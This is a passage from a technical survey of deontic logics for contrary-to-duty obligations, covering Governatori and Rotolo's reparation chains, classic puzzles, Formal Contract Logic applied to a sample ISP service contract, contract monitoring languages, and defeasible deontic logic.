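An explicit system as a whole gives a situation the worst grade that any of its norms gives it. Standard deontic logic has no middle grade, although *Modeling Contrary-to-Duty with CP-nets* (2020) points out that obeying a contrary-to-duty obligation leads to a better but still imperfect world.

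The formal definition of "sub-ideal" is slightly too broad because it is a conditional, which is true of any situation to which the norm does not apply. Taken literally, it means that a person who has never borrowed a book would count as sub-ideal under the rules for borrowers. The definitions in words avoid this problem.

The grades depend on merging the norms first. Suppose a borrower has not returned the book but has paid the fine, and the library's code still has two separate norms. The situation is ideal with respect to ¬return ⊢ fine, because the borrower has paid. It is non-ideal with respect to ⊢ return, because that norm is broken and has no repair attached. The worse grade counts, so the situation is non-ideal whether or not the borrower pays. After merging, the only norm is ⊢ return ⊗ fine, and the situation is sub-ideal.

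Pruning matters as much as merging here, because if ⊢ return stayed in the system beside the chain, the borrower's situation would still be non-ideal. The example also illustrates most clearly the authors' view that a norm has its meaning only within a system. The consequences of breaking "Return the book" depend on whether the code contains a rule about fines, even though the wording is the same in both cases.

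These definitions have a gap when a repair applies only to some people. Let the code be "borrowers must return the book" and "an adult who does not must pay a fine". ⊗I gives adult ⊢ return ⊗ fine. This chain applies only to adults, and subsumption requires matching conditions, so it does not subsume the general norm ⊢ return. The general norm therefore stays, and an adult who pays the fine is still non-ideal. A drafter can avoid this by stating the duty to return books separately for adults and children, but merging was supposed to make such care unnecessary.

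### Why the order of merging and pruning matters

Governatori and Rotolo use four norms to show that an explicit system can depend on the order of operations. They state them in bare letters, which can be filled in with the duties of a supplier:

- N1: perishable ⊢ on time ⊗ notify. Perishable goods must arrive on time, failing which the supplier must notify the buyer.
- N2: order ⊢ on time ⊗ replace ⊗ refund ⊗ damages.
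- N3: order, ¬on time, ¬replace ⊢ refund.
- N4: order, perishable, ¬replace ⊢ on time ⊗ refund.

N2 subsumes N3, which only repeats part of N2's chain. But N1 and N3 together yield N4 by ⊗I. If N3 is pruned first, N4 can no longer be derived.

The difference can determine whether a supplier is in breach. Suppose an order of perishable goods arrives late, and the supplier neither replaces nor refunds it but does notify the buyer and pay damages. Pruning N1, N2 and N3 first leaves N1 and N2, which have both been violated and repaired, so the situation is sub-ideal. Merging first adds N4, under which the supplier owed a refund and has no further way to make up for not giving one, so the situation is non-ideal.

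The authors fix the order by requiring all merging to come before any pruning. They say that an explicit system then always exists and is unique, at least when all the formulas in the norms are literals. In 2002 they had listed the conditions for its existence as an open question. Two programs need a fixed order to agree about the same contract, but in this example merging first seems to give the worse answer. N2 expressly allows damages to make up for a missing refund, and N4 is harsher only because merging N1 with N3 left out the damages clause.

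### Four puzzles

To determine what ought to be done in a situation, the system finds the smallest consistent additions to the facts that make the situation at least sub-ideal. The added literals are the obligations.

In Chisholm's case, let g stand for Jones going to help and t for his telling the neighbours. The norms are ⊢ g, g ⊢ t and ¬g ⊢ ¬t, and the fact is ¬g. Merging the first and third norms gives ⊢ g ⊗ ¬t and leaves g ⊢ t unchanged. The situation is sub-ideal if Jones doesn't tell the neighbours and non-ideal if he does, so he ought not to tell them. No duty to tell them arises, because g ⊢ t applies only when Jones goes.

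The pragmatic oddity does not arise either, since the system never combines "go" and "don't tell" into a single duty. But additions must be consistent with the facts, so once Jones has stayed at home, "Jones ought to go" is no longer among the obligations. Parent and van der Torre (2017), in *Detachment in Normative Systems*, argue that a logic of norms should still derive an obligation after someone violates it, just as a speeding driver is still obliged to obey the speed limit. Governatori and Rotolo agree that violating a duty does not cancel it, but their system records the broken duty only by classifying the situation as sub-ideal instead of ideal.

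The definition also raises a difficulty when there are no facts, before Jones has decided anything. It then allows two sets of additions, one in which he goes and tells and one in which he stays at home and doesn't tell. The paper's answer is that one must choose the more ideal of the two, but it leaves a way of measuring this for future work. It also notes that there is not always a best option. If two chains list the same two repairs in opposite orders, neither repair ranks higher.

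Forrester's murderer is harder for the system to represent. The norms are ⊢ ¬k (do not kill) and k ⊢ g (if you kill, kill gently), which merge into ⊢ ¬k ⊗ g. Given k, the system correctly derives that the killing ought to be gentle. However, the paradox depends on killing gently implying killing, and the language cannot express this because it has no Boolean connectives ("and", "or", "if … then"). The system therefore allows a situation in which Smith kills gently without killing, and classes it as ideal.

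Governatori and Rotolo suggest replacing k ⊢ g with k ⊢ k, "if you kill, you ought to kill", which is the conclusion that standard deontic logic wrongly draws. Merging then gives ⊢ ¬k ⊗ k, and a situation with a killing is sub-ideal, so no contradiction follows. But ¬k ⊗ k has the form a ⊗ ¬a, which the system equates with ⊤, so the ban on killing becomes a norm that nobody can fail to satisfy. This equation also conflicts with the grades, which rank not killing above killing, while ⊤ is equally true in both cases. The original version with ¬k ⊗ g is more convincing, if one accepts that the link between g and k has to be understood outside the logic.

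The Reykjavik scenario comes from the philosopher Marvin Belzer. In one version, described in *A Logic of Deliberation* (Belzer 1986), Nixon tells you a secret, and you promise not to tell Reagan and not to tell Gorbachev. You also promise that if you tell either of them, you will tell the other. You then tell Gorbachev. Belzer objects to rewriting the first promise as "don't tell Reagan unless you tell Gorbachev", and the second in the same way, because this leaves out the important fact that telling neither is better than telling both.

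The violation operator preserves that fact. If r stands for telling Reagan and g for telling Gorbachev, the norms merge into ⊢ ¬g ⊗ r and ⊢ ¬r ⊗ g. Telling neither is ideal, telling both is sub-ideal, and telling only one is non-ideal. Since you have told Gorbachev, you ought to tell Reagan. "Don't tell Reagan" and "tell Reagan" do not count as a conflict, because the code includes an obligation that applies when you break the first promise.

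The Möbius strip is an example by David Makinson, which Parent and van der Torre present as a question about dinner invitations. If Alice is invited, Bob should be; if Bob is invited, Carol should be; and if Carol is invited, Alice should not be. Given that Alice is invited, it follows in the system that Bob and Carol should be invited too. This agrees with Makinson's intuition, but Parent and van der Torre report that there is no consensus. In a later paper, Makinson and van der Torre treated the case as a dilemma with three possible outcomes: inviting Bob and inviting Carol are both obligatory, only inviting Bob is, or neither is.

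The published derivation mistakenly drops a condition. It merges "if Carol is invited, Alice should not be" with "if Alice is invited, Bob should be" to obtain ⊢ ¬alice ⊗ bob, but ⊗I requires Carol's invitation to remain as a condition. Restoring the condition doesn't change the answer when Alice has been invited, but it matters when nobody has been, because the published chain, unlike the original norms, forbids inviting Alice in all circumstances.

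A more serious worry is that inviting Bob now counts as compensation for inviting Alice, though nothing in the story suggests this. Under ⊗I, any norm that applies when something forbidden happens counts as a repair, whether or not the lawgiver intended it as one. Likewise, telling Reagan becomes the repair for telling Gorbachev, and killing gently becomes the repair for killing. *Thou Shalt is not You Will* (2014), which also uses ⊗, acknowledges in a footnote that an obligation may respond to a violation without legally compensating for it. A duty to report an accident that one has negligently caused would be an example. In the system, a driver who reports the accident would count as having repaired the negligence.

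### Ordered disjunction

Governatori and Rotolo describe ⊗ as a kind of ordered disjunction, and refer to the logic in Brewka, Benferhat and Le Berre's *Qualitative choice logic* (2004). Its connective, written here as ×, expresses ranked preferences: a × b means "a if possible, and if not, then at least b". Brewka's *Logic Programming with Ordered Disjunction* gives the example of someone going to a conference who would most like a hotel within walking distance, would next prefer one that provides transport, and would settle for public transport.

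A formula gets a score in each situation, where 1 is best and ∞ means that the formula is not satisfied. Bernreiter, Maly and Woltran (2021) give the exact definition in *Choice Logics and Their Computational Properties*. If a is satisfied, a × b has the score of a. If only b is satisfied, it has the score of b plus the number of finite scores a can have. A simple literal can have only one finite score, so the score of a chain of different literals is the position of the first literal that holds.

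| Situation | Grade under return ⊗ fine ⊗ card | Score under return × fine × card |
|---|---|---|
| Book returned on time | ideal | 1 |
| Not returned, fine paid | sub-ideal | 2 |
| Not returned, fine unpaid, card handed in | sub-ideal | 3 |
| None of these | non-ideal | ∞ |

Unlike the three grades, the scores therefore distinguish an early repair from a late one. Governatori and Rotolo see an advantage in having only three grades, since an earlier theory by Andrew Jones and Ingmar Pörn needed sub-sub-ideal worlds and further levels below them. But Governatori and Rotolo also suggest adding a degree of violation, modelled on the scores in qualitative choice logic, to identify the most ideal option.

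That addition would require changes to the equations. Both connectives are associative. Deleting a later duplicate leaves the ranking of situations unchanged, but it can change a score: if only c holds, a × b × a × c scores 4 and a × b × c scores 3. The equations for ⊤ and ⊥ fare less well under Bernreiter and colleagues' definitions:

| Equation for ⊗ | Score of the left side with × | Score of the right side | Same? |
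|---|---|---|---|
| a ⊗ ¬a ≡ ⊤ | 1 if a, 2 if not | always 1 | No |
| a ⊗ ⊤ ≡ ⊤ | 1 if a, 2 if not | always 1 | No |
| ⊤ ⊗ a ≡ ⊤ | always 1 | always 1 | Yes |
| a ⊗ ⊥ ≡ a | 1 if a, ∞ if not | 1 if a, ∞ if not | Yes |
| ⊥ ⊗ a ≡ a | 2 if a, ∞ if not | 1 if a, ∞ if not | No |

All five equations are correct if all that matters is whether a norm is satisfied in some way. Three of them fail if it also matters how well the norm is satisfied, which was the reason for introducing an ordered connective. The authors observe that chains containing ⊤ or ⊥ lose their order and behave much like an ordinary "or".

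The order in × also expresses only preference, whereas in ⊗ each later element compensates for a violation of the one before it. A traveller who books the hotel with transport when there is one within walking distance has made a poor choice but violated no obligation, while a borrower who pays the fine has violated one. × has no counterpart to ⊗I, which assembles a chain from norms scattered through a code, so anyone using × must write out the whole ranking.

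Brewka's logic programs are closer to reparation chains in form, because they allow × only in the conclusions of rules. Each rule has a series of options. For example, the third option of a rule for a × b × c is to conclude c if neither a nor b can be derived. This is much like reading the third element of a reparation chain as a separate norm, except that a chain moves to its next element when an obligation has been violated, while Brewka's rule moves to its next option when a literal cannot be derived.

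Brewka also compared situations involving several rules, by looking at which rules each situation satisfies to each degree. Adding up the scores instead would assume that second place in one rule is as bad as second place in another. Norms raise the same problem, perhaps more acutely, since repairing a late library return and repairing an assault may both come second in their chains.

Maly and Woltran later argued that the semantics of qualitative choice logic is unintuitive in many situations and proposed a different one for the same language, so the logic was not a settled standard to borrow from.

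### Questions left open

The two logics treat negation differently. In qualitative choice logic, ¬(a × b) is true only when a and b are both false. Governatori and Rotolo reject this for ⊗ because they want ¬(a ⊗ b) to mean that b does not repair a violation of a. They consider adding a second consequence relation for permissions, under which ¬(a ⊗ b) would mean that someone who has violated a is permitted not to do b. For example, if paying the fine does not make up for a late return, a late borrower may decline to pay. But the language also allows ¬(a ⊗ b) ⊗ c, and Governatori and Rotolo could not say what c would repair.

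They were also unsure what a chain means when it appears among the conditions of a norm. It might mean that b repairs a, as in "if paying the fine makes up for a late return, the library may not also suspend the borrower". They postponed the question and defined the three grades only for norms in which every condition and every element of a chain is a literal.

The system also lacked a semantics against which to prove that its rules derive all and only the right norms. In 2002 the authors expected to find one based on possible worlds. By 2006 they thought the scores of qualitative choice logic were a better starting point. Meanwhile, they had begun combining ⊗ with defeasible logic to represent business contracts, in which contrary-to-duty obligations are very common.

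## A formal language for contracts, 2004 to 2009

Contracts were a natural first use for the violation operator because their drafters expect breaches and set out the consequences in advance. For example, a customer who pays late owes interest, and a supplier whose customer keeps paying late may end the agreement. Governatori and Milosevic's *Dealing with contract violations* (2005) presented a logic for such clauses, called Formal Contract Logic. Later work also uses the name Formal Contract Language, and both are abbreviated FCL.

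FCL was designed for contract monitoring, in which a program compares a record of what the parties do with what they owe each other. The program needs every obligation in the contract, including those that follow only from two clauses read together. FCL therefore uses the merging rule from the logic of violations to make implied clauses explicit before monitoring starts.

### Parties, events and chains

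FCL has two kinds of basic symbol, one for states, such as being a premium customer, and one for events, such as the arrival of an invoice. These symbols and their negations are literals. The negation of an event means that the time for it has lapsed. If α is "replacement occurred within 3 days", ¬α holds once three days have passed without a replacement. Events can also be combined, with α;β meaning "α and then β", α ∧ β meaning both, and α ∨ β meaning either.

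A modal literal is a literal with an operator in front of it, either O for obligation or P for permission. The operators carry labels for the parties, so Oₛ,ₚ A means that s, the subject, has an obligation towards p, the beneficiary, to do A. In a contract between two parties, the beneficiary must be the other party, so the examples below leave it out. They use Oₛ and Pₛ for the supplier's obligations and permissions, and Oₚ and Pₚ for the purchaser's.

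A rule has the form A₁, …, Aₙ ⊢ C. The conditions can be plain or modal literals, which means that a rule can depend on someone's having an obligation as well as on what has happened. The conclusion C is a single modal literal or a reparation chain. Chains take one of two forms:

- Ol₁ ⊗ … ⊗ Olₙ, in which every element is an obligation;
- Ol₁ ⊗ … ⊗ Olₙ ⊗ Pl, in which the last element is a permission.

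A permission can make up for a violation, as when a customer gains the right to charge a supplier for late delivery. But nobody can violate a permission. A customer who chooses not to charge the supplier has violated nothing, so an element placed after the permission in the chain would never come into force.

### The contract between ABC Company and ISP Plus

Governatori, Milosevic and colleagues (2007), in *On compliance of business processes with business contracts*, worked through a one-year contract, starting on 30 January 2006, under which ABC Company (the purchaser) buys an application-server service from ISP Plus (the supplier). The surcharge and discount clauses used earlier to illustrate defeasible proofs come from the same contract. The FCL version omits them and the other definitions, such as that of "premium customer", because nobody can breach a definition. The rules below cover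 the clauses that someone can breach or that give a party a right. Numbers in the names are days.

| Clause | Provision | Rule |
|---|---|---|
| 4.2 | The purchaser must place an order within 7 days of commencement | begin ⊢ Oₚ firstOrder7 |
| 5.1a | The service must meet the published quality standard | service ⊢ Oₛ quality |
| 5.1b | The supplier must replace a substandard service within 3 days of notification | ¬quality ⊢ Oₛ replace3 |
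| 5.1c | Otherwise the supplier must give a refund and pay a $1000 penalty | ¬replace3 ⊢ Oₛ refund&penalty |
| 5.2 | The supplier must make the service available within 1 day of an order | purchaseOrder ⊢ Oₛ deliver1 |
| 5.3a | After a failure of everything in 5.1, the purchaser may charge $100 an hour | service, ¬quality, ¬replace3, ¬refund&penalty ⊢ Pₚ charge |
| 5.3b | After late delivery, the purchaser may charge the same rate | purchaseOrder, ¬deliver1 ⊢ Pₚ charge |
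| 6.1 | The purchaser must pay an invoice within 7 days, or else pay with 5% interest | invoice ⊢ Oₚ pay7 ⊗ Oₚ payWithInterest |
| 7.1 | After three late payments, the supplier may end the contract | 3latePayments ⊢ Pₛ terminate |

Deadlines appear in FCL only as part of the names of literals. FCL cannot work out that a service ordered on Monday and delivered on Thursday is late, so another program or a person has to decide whether "deliver1" or "¬deliver1" has occurred. "Refund&penalty" is also a single literal, and a supplier who gives the refund but does not pay the $1000 penalty has not satisfied it.

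Rules 5.3a and 5.3b depart from the contract's wording. Clause 5.3 gives the purchaser the right to charge if "the conditions stated in 4.1 or 4.2 are not met", but those clauses cover the purchaser's own duties to follow the price list and place the first order. Read literally, clause 5.3 would produce the chain begin ⊢ Oₚ firstOrder7 ⊗ Pₚ charge, under which a purchaser who fails to order anything may bill the supplier for it. Governatori and colleagues attach the right to 5.1 and 5.2 instead, which is surely what the drafter intended. Even then, a charge for each hour that the service is "not delivered" suits late delivery better than faulty delivery.

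### Merging the clauses

Normalisation merges and prunes the rules as in the logic of violations, and then looks for conflicts. Governatori and colleagues assume that this contract has no conflicts, so only merging and deletion matter here. The quality clauses merge as follows:

1. Rule 5.1a requires "quality" and rule 5.1b applies when it fails. Together they give service ⊢ Oₛ quality ⊗ Oₛ replace3.
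2. Rule 5.1c applies when the last element of that chain fails. Adding it gives service ⊢ Oₛ quality ⊗ Oₛ replace3 ⊗ Oₛ refund&penalty.
3. Rule 5.3a applies when all three duties have failed, and its remaining condition, "service", is already there. It adds Pₚ charge to the end.

Rules 5.2 and 5.3b merge in one step. Rule 6.1 is a chain from the start. Rule 4.2 has nothing to merge with, because no rule has ¬firstOrder7 as a condition, and 7.1 depends on a count of late payments. The published normal form therefore has five rules:

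- 4.2: begin ⊢ Oₚ firstOrder7
- 5.1: service ⊢ Oₛ quality ⊗ Oₛ replace3 ⊗ Oₛ refund&penalty ⊗ Pₚ charge
- 5.2: purchaseOrder ⊢ Oₛ deliver1 ⊗ Pₚ charge
- 6.1: invoice ⊢ Oₚ pay7 ⊗ Oₚ payWithInterest
- 7.1: 3latePayments ⊢ Pₛ terminate

This form makes gaps easy to find. Rule 4.2 is an obligation with no repair, so the contract provides no remedy if ABC Company never orders anything. In 5.1 and 5.2 the chain goes from the supplier's obligations to a right for the purchaser, which arises when the supplier fails to meet the last obligation.

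### One run of events

Suppose ABC Company orders promptly and ISP Plus delivers on time, but the service is faulty and both sides then miss deadlines. The dates are invented, but the obligations follow from the normal form.

| Date | What happens | What comes into force | Whose it is |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 January | The contract begins | Place a first order by 6 February (4.2) | Purchaser's duty |
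| 2 February | The purchaser places the order | Make the service available within a day (5.2) | Supplier's duty |
| 3 February | The supplier delivers | Meet the quality standard (5.1) | Supplier's duty |
| 4 February | The supplier sends an invoice | Pay by 11 February (6.1) | Purchaser's duty |
| 8 February | The purchaser reports that the service is below standard | Replace it by 11 February (5.1) | Supplier's duty |
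| 12 February | Neither a replacement nor a payment has arrived | Give a refund and pay $1000 (5.1) | Supplier's duty |
| | | Pay with interest (6.1) | Purchaser's duty |
| 14 February | The purchaser pays with interest; the supplier gives the refund but refuses to pay the $1000 | Charge $100 an hour (5.1) | Purchaser's right |

No rule makes either chain depend on the other, so ABC Company still has a duty to pay if the service is faulty. A drafter who wanted to let the purchaser withhold payment would have to add a clause.

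The last step occurs only because the supplier refuses outright. The contract sets no deadline for the refund and penalty, so a supplier who keeps promising to pay later never clearly violates that duty, and the purchaser's right to charge never clearly begins. Payment with interest has the same problem.

### Rules that the definition does not remove

The published normal form contains neither 5.1b nor 5.1c as a separate rule, although the long chain in 5.1 does not subsume them under the definition that Governatori and colleagues give. Under that definition, a rule that repeats a later part of a chain is redundant only if its conditions are exactly the chain's conditions plus the failures of the earlier elements. In 5.1, the duty to replace has the conditions "service" and "¬quality", but rule 5.1b has only "¬quality". Rule 5.1c has only "¬replace3" and lacks the "service" and "¬quality"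 that the definition also requires.

Further merging doesn't remove the difficulty. Rules 5.1b and 5.1c combine into ¬quality ⊢ Oₛ replace3 ⊗ Oₛ refund&penalty, which subsumes 5.1b because it has the same conditions and its chain starts with the same duty. But the merged rule also lacks "service", so 5.1 does not subsume it. The definition, applied as written, therefore leaves at least two extra rules in the normal form, the merged rule and 5.1c.

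Loosening the definition would not justify deleting these two rules either. A rule could reasonably absorb another that has more conditions, because the second adds nothing in the cases it covers. But these two rules have fewer conditions than the chain, so they apply in cases where the chain does not.

In the run above, the extra rules produce the same duties at the same moments, but in other runs they can change what the supplier owes. For example, the supplier's server may work perfectly and need no replacement. If the monitor records "¬replace3" whenever three days pass without a replacement, rule 5.1c requires the supplier to give a refund and pay a $1000 penalty despite having done nothing wrong. The long chain requires neither, because its first duty, the quality duty, has not been violated.

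The extra rules can also change the grade of a situation. Suppose that the purchaser charges the hourly rate after 14 February. Governatori and colleagues count a violation as repaired if a later element of the chain occurs after the earlier ones have failed, and "charge" is the last element of 5.1. The situation is therefore sub-ideal under the published normal form. If 5.1c is kept, the situation is non-ideal, because the supplier has not satisfied "refund&penalty" and 5.1c contains no alternative.

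The harsher grade seems better here, though only by luck. A purchaser can charge a supplier without getting the money. Under the published chain, the supplier's breach counts as repaired if the purchaser insists on the charge, but not if the purchaser waives it. Governatori and colleagues seem to overlook the permission when they grade sample runs, since they call "refund&penalty" the last possible reparation.

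The simplest remedy is to write the missing conditions into the original rules. Rule 5.1b becomes service, ¬quality ⊢ Oₛ replace3, and 5.1c becomes service, ¬quality, ¬replace3 ⊢ Oₛ refund&penalty. The long chain then subsumes both rules without any change to the definition. Governatori and colleagues do much the same in their smaller examples. Their rule for late payment has only "¬pay7" as its condition when they illustrate merging, but they add "invoice" when they illustrate subsumption.

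The published normal form probably represents the contract better than the rules it came from, since clause 5.1 is plainly about services supplied under the agreement. But a program that followed the published definition would not produce that normal form, and two programmers who noticed the problem might solve it differently.

### Translating FCL into a monitoring language

Before Governatori and Milosevic wrote their paper, Milosevic and other researchers had developed Business Contract Language (BCL) to monitor contracts as they are carried out, and had tested a prototype on several examples. They extended BCL as they met more complicated contracts, and FCL was meant to give the extended language a logical foundation.

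BCL represents a contract as a set of policies. The policy for clause 5.2, for example, has these parts:

- a role, the supplier;
- a modality, which here is an obligation;
- a trigger, the arrival of a purchase order;
- a behaviour, which is that the goods become available no more than one day after the date of the order.

A policy can also have a guard, a condition that must hold before the monitor checks the policy. BCL can compare dates, keep running totals of what a customer has spent, and detect patterns such as more than three outages in any one week. FCL can do none of these things. BCL uses guards to link a duty to its repair. When a party breaks a policy, the monitor generates a violation event, and the guard of another policy can test for that event.

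In the translation from FCL to this structure, the subject of an obligation becomes the role, and the operator becomes the modality. Conditions that are events become the trigger, and those that are states become the guard. Each element of a chain becomes a separate policy. Rule 6.1, for example, yields two policies. The first requires payment within 7 days of an invoice. The second requires payment with interest, and its guard tests whether the purchaser has violated the first.

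The published translation has an error that affects longer chains. Every policy after the first has the same guard, which tests for a violation of the first. If rule 5.1 were translated this way, missing the quality standard would immediately bring the duty to replace, the duty to refund and the right to charge into force together. A supplier who replaced the service the next day would still owe a refund. Each guard should test for a violation of the policy just before it. Governatori and Milosevic illustrate the translation with clause 7.1, which has no chain, and clause 6.1, whose chain has a single repair, so their examples don't show the error.

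They report no program that performs the translation. They left conflicts between policies for later work and suggested that defeasible logic, with its priorities, would handle them well.

### RuleML and DR-CONTRACT

Governatori and Hoang's *DR-CONTRACT*, also from 2005, describes the design of a system that does use defeasible logic. Its chains appear in the conclusions of defeasible rules, so one theory can hold both the pricing exceptions and the obligations.

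Governatori and Hoang chose RuleML, an XML format for rules, for exchanging contracts between programs. RuleML had no way to mark a conclusion as an obligation or to say what follows a violation, so they added elements for both. An obligation or permission has attributes for its subject and beneficiary. A "behaviour" element represents a reparation chain as a sequence of obligations with at most one permission, which must come last. Other elements let a drafter name a violation directly or refer back to a standard penalty used in several clauses. These further elements are abbreviations and don't extend what the language can express.

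The sample encoding of clause 6.1 has the right structure but the wrong interest rate. The contract sets interest at 5%, but the encoded rule multiplies the amount by 1.07. No check of the XML or the logic would catch this error, because a rule charging 7% is also well formed.

The design has four main modules:

1. A parser turns the RuleML document into a defeasible theory.
2. A normaliser merges the rules, removes redundant ones and compiles away the priorities. It stores the result so that the work need not be repeated.
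3. A loader turns data about the case, written in the web format RDF, into facts.
4. An inference engine derives the conclusions, which the system then exports to a user or to a monitor such as BCL.

If the first element of a chain is obligatory and its negation is a fact, the engine moves on to the next element without needing a violation event.

Governatori and Hoang had implemented only the inference engine, with prototypes in Python and Java. The Python version could handle some benchmark theories with more than 50,000 rules. They say the algorithm runs in linear time, but their bound is the number of distinct modal literals multiplied by the number of rules. If both double, the bound quadruples, so it is weaker than the linear bound Maher proved for defeasible logic without chains.

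### Other ways to represent a contract

The main rival at the time was the courteous logic program, a set of rules with priorities for settling conflicts. Grosof, Labrou and Chan proposed such programs for electronic commerce in *A Declarative Approach to Business Rules in Contracts*. They used "contract" to mean a description of goods and services offered or sought, plus side agreements. Grosof and Poon's *SweetDeal* (2003) built on this work so that software agents could create, evaluate, negotiate and execute contracts using the same rules at each stage.

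The two approaches handle exceptions similarly. Governatori and Hoang describe courteous logic programs as one variant of defeasible logic, so either could handle the surcharge clauses. But *SweetDeal* has no operators for obligation and permission, so, as Governatori and Milosevic point out, the individual rules have to encode the treatment of violations. A programmer can write "if the replacement is late, a refund is due" as an ordinary rule, but the program then has no general way to identify the refund as a repair of an earlier failure. It therefore could not merge the two clauses or distinguish a repaired breach from an unrepaired one.

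*Contract Automata* (Azzopardi, Pace and colleagues, 2016) presents a later alternative that starts from the interaction between the parties. It represents a contract as a diagram of states, each labelled with the obligations and permissions in force there. The parties' actions move the contract from one state to another. Azzopardi and colleagues criticise Governatori and Milosevic's work for not analysing how a clause that binds one party also restricts the other.

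Suppose, for example, that the supplier in the ISP contract can replace a faulty service only with the purchaser's cooperation, and the purchaser refuses. In FCL, once the three days pass, "¬replace3" becomes true and the supplier owes a refund and $1000. Labelling the purchaser as beneficiary does not change this, because no rule uses the label to decide what the beneficiary must do. In a contract automaton, an obligation to perform a shared action also requires the other party to make the action possible. The supplier would still be in breach for not replacing the service, but so would the purchaser, for making the replacement impossible.

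The same idea undermines FCL's reason for placing permissions last. In a contract automaton, one party violates the other's permission by giving them no opportunity to use it. Permissions can therefore have repairs. For example, if a passenger may take a bag on board and the airline prevents it, the airline must put the bag in the hold. FCL can express this only indirectly, as a separate obligation on the airline not to prevent the passenger from taking the bag, followed by its repair.

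Azzopardi and colleagues tried three ways of adding repairs to their automata. The first adds special transitions that the automaton follows after a violation, but if several clauses are in force, these transitions don't show which one was violated. The second labels each such transition with the violated clause. In the third, a state can contain a whole contract and a second contract that takes effect if someone violates the first. In their example, an airline that cancels a flight must book a hotel room, failing that provide a voucher, and failing that pay compensation.

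FCL could express the airline's three duties as one chain. Each chain belongs to a particular obligation, so it is always clear which failure a repair addresses. But each element of a chain is a single literal, whereas a nested automaton can represent a repair with several steps and mark where it ends. Azzopardi and colleagues intend automata as a low-level form into which a program could translate contracts that people write in a more readable language.

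## Reparation chains inside defeasible deontic logic, 2005 to 2013

Governatori and Hoang's 2005 contract system already put reparation chains into the conclusions of defeasible rules. Governatori, Olivieri and colleagues (2012) gave the full logic in *Computing Strong and Weak Permissions in Defeasible Logic*, with an algorithm and exact conditions for proving obligations and permissions from such rules. A journal published the work in 2013. In *A Defeasible Deontic Logic for Pragmatic Oddity*, Governatori, Colombo Tosatto and Rotolo (2021) mainly wanted to control when two obligations combine into one, but they also gave a more concise account of how chains work, without permissions.

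The two versions give the same results when the facts settle whether people have met each obligation in a chain. Otherwise their results differ, and the results of the 2021 definitions also differ from those of the 2021 algorithm.

### Constitutive and prescriptive rules

Constitutive rules, written with a plain arrow (⇒), derive what is the case. Prescriptive rules, written ⇒O, derive what is obligatory, and only they can have a reparation chain as their conclusion. Take a building with a restricted room:

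- r0: badgeSwipe ⇒ enter. Someone who swipes a badge at the door has normally entered the room.
- r1: ⇒O ¬enter ⊗ leave ⊗ report. Nobody may enter. Whoever enters must leave, and whoever fails to leave must report to security.
- r2: emergency ⇒O enter. In an emergency, the officer on duty must enter.
- Priority: r2 > r1.

The arrow marks a rule's conclusion as an obligation, so the conclusions of r1 and r2 contain plain literals without O. Obligations can also be conditions of other rules. The condition "enter" requires +∂enter, "O enter" requires +∂O enter, and "¬O enter" requires −∂O enter, a proof that entering is not obligatory.

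Constitutive and prescriptive conclusions never contradict each other. If both +∂enter and +∂O ¬enter hold, someone has entered a room they ought not to have entered, which is a violation.

The 2012 version has no constitutive rules, so a plain literal holds only if it is a fact. A program based on it would need "enter" in its data, whereas the 2021 version can infer an entry from the badge record. Such inference is useful because whether someone has broken a rule is often a matter of interpretation, and the interpretation can have exceptions of its own. For example, a further rule could block r0 when the door was jammed.

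In this logic, a drafter can write chains directly, or a program can merge them from separate clauses, as in FCL. Some statutes already have the form of a chain. Section 29 of Australia's National Consumer Credit Protection Act 2009 forbids credit activities without a licence and states the penalties. Governatori and colleagues write the ban and the civil penalty of 2,000 penalty units as one chain. Their rule leaves out the criminal penalty, which is 200 penalty units, two years' imprisonment or both.

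### The conditions for proving an obligation

A rule can support any element of its chain, but it supports a later element only if people have broken the duties before it. In the 2021 version, a prescriptive rule is applicable for q at position j of its chain when:

- every condition of the rule holds, and
- for every element c before position j, both +∂O c and +∂~c have already appeared in the proof.

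Each earlier element is provably obligatory and provably violated. Position 1 has no earlier elements, so only the rule's conditions matter there.

The conditions for +∂O have the same shape as those for +∂ in ordinary defeasible logic. If Oq is a fact, +∂O q follows at once. Otherwise it requires all of the following:

1. Neither O~q nor ¬Oq is a fact.
2. Some defeasible prescriptive rule is applicable for q at some position.
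3. Every prescriptive rule with ~q anywhere in its chain is either discarded for ~q or weaker than some prescriptive rule that is applicable for q.

To establish −∂O q, a proof must show that Oq is not a fact and that at least one of these holds:

- O~q or ¬Oq is a fact.
- Every defeasible prescriptive rule for q is discarded.
- Some rule is applicable for ~q, and every rule for q is either discarded or not superior to it.

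A rule is discarded if it demonstrably cannot support the literal, either because one of its conditions demonstrably fails or because its chain cannot reach the literal. By the principle of strong negation, a chain cannot get past an element c if −∂O c or −∂~c holds, that is, if c is not obligatory or there is no proof that anyone has violated it. The next example uses this definition, although neither paper states it in quite this form.

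### The restricted room

Suppose that someone has entered the room and not left. The proof is:

1. +∂enter, because it is a fact.
2. +∂¬leave, because it is a fact.
3. −∂emergency, because there is no fact or rule for it.
4. +∂O ¬enter, by r1 at position 1. Line 3 discards r2, the only opposing rule.
5. +∂O leave, by r1 at position 2, using lines 1 and 4.
6. +∂O report, by r1 at position 3, using lines 1, 2, 4 and 5.

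Line 4 stays in force after the violation. In the 2006 logic of violations, a broken duty appeared only in the grade given to the situation, but here the broken duty and the duty that repairs it are both conclusions. They cause no contradiction. Governatori and colleagues prove that no literal is both obligatory and forbidden if the priorities contain no cycles and the facts contain no conflicting obligations.

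The conclusions for four sets of facts are:

| Facts | ¬enter | leave | report |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | +∂O | −∂O | −∂O |
| enter | +∂O | +∂O | −∂O |
| enter, ¬leave | +∂O | +∂O | +∂O |
| enter, emergency | −∂O | −∂O | −∂O |

In the last row, r2 is applicable and beats r1 at the first element, which gives +∂O enter and −∂O ¬enter. The officer has done what r1 normally forbids, but r1 can support "leave" only if ¬enter is obligatory. Since it is not, there is no violation to compensate for. The logic thus separates exceptions from violations, as Prakken and Sergot wanted, without a special clause.

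An officer who stays outside during the emergency violates the obligation from r2. Since r2 has no second element, the violation has no repair.

If the drafter omits r2 > r1, the two rules block each other in an emergency. Entering is then neither obligatory nor forbidden, and someone who enters still incurs no further obligation.

### Priorities at each element

A priority between two rules matters only where their chains contain opposite literals, and only when both rules are applicable for those literals. Add a rule for lockdowns, during which nobody may leave the room they are in:

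- r3: lockdown ⇒O ¬leave, with r3 > r1.

This rule has no effect on the ban on entering. If someone enters during a lockdown, they violate the ban, and r1 becomes applicable for "leave" at position 2. But r3 defeats r1 at that position, so the intruder must stay.

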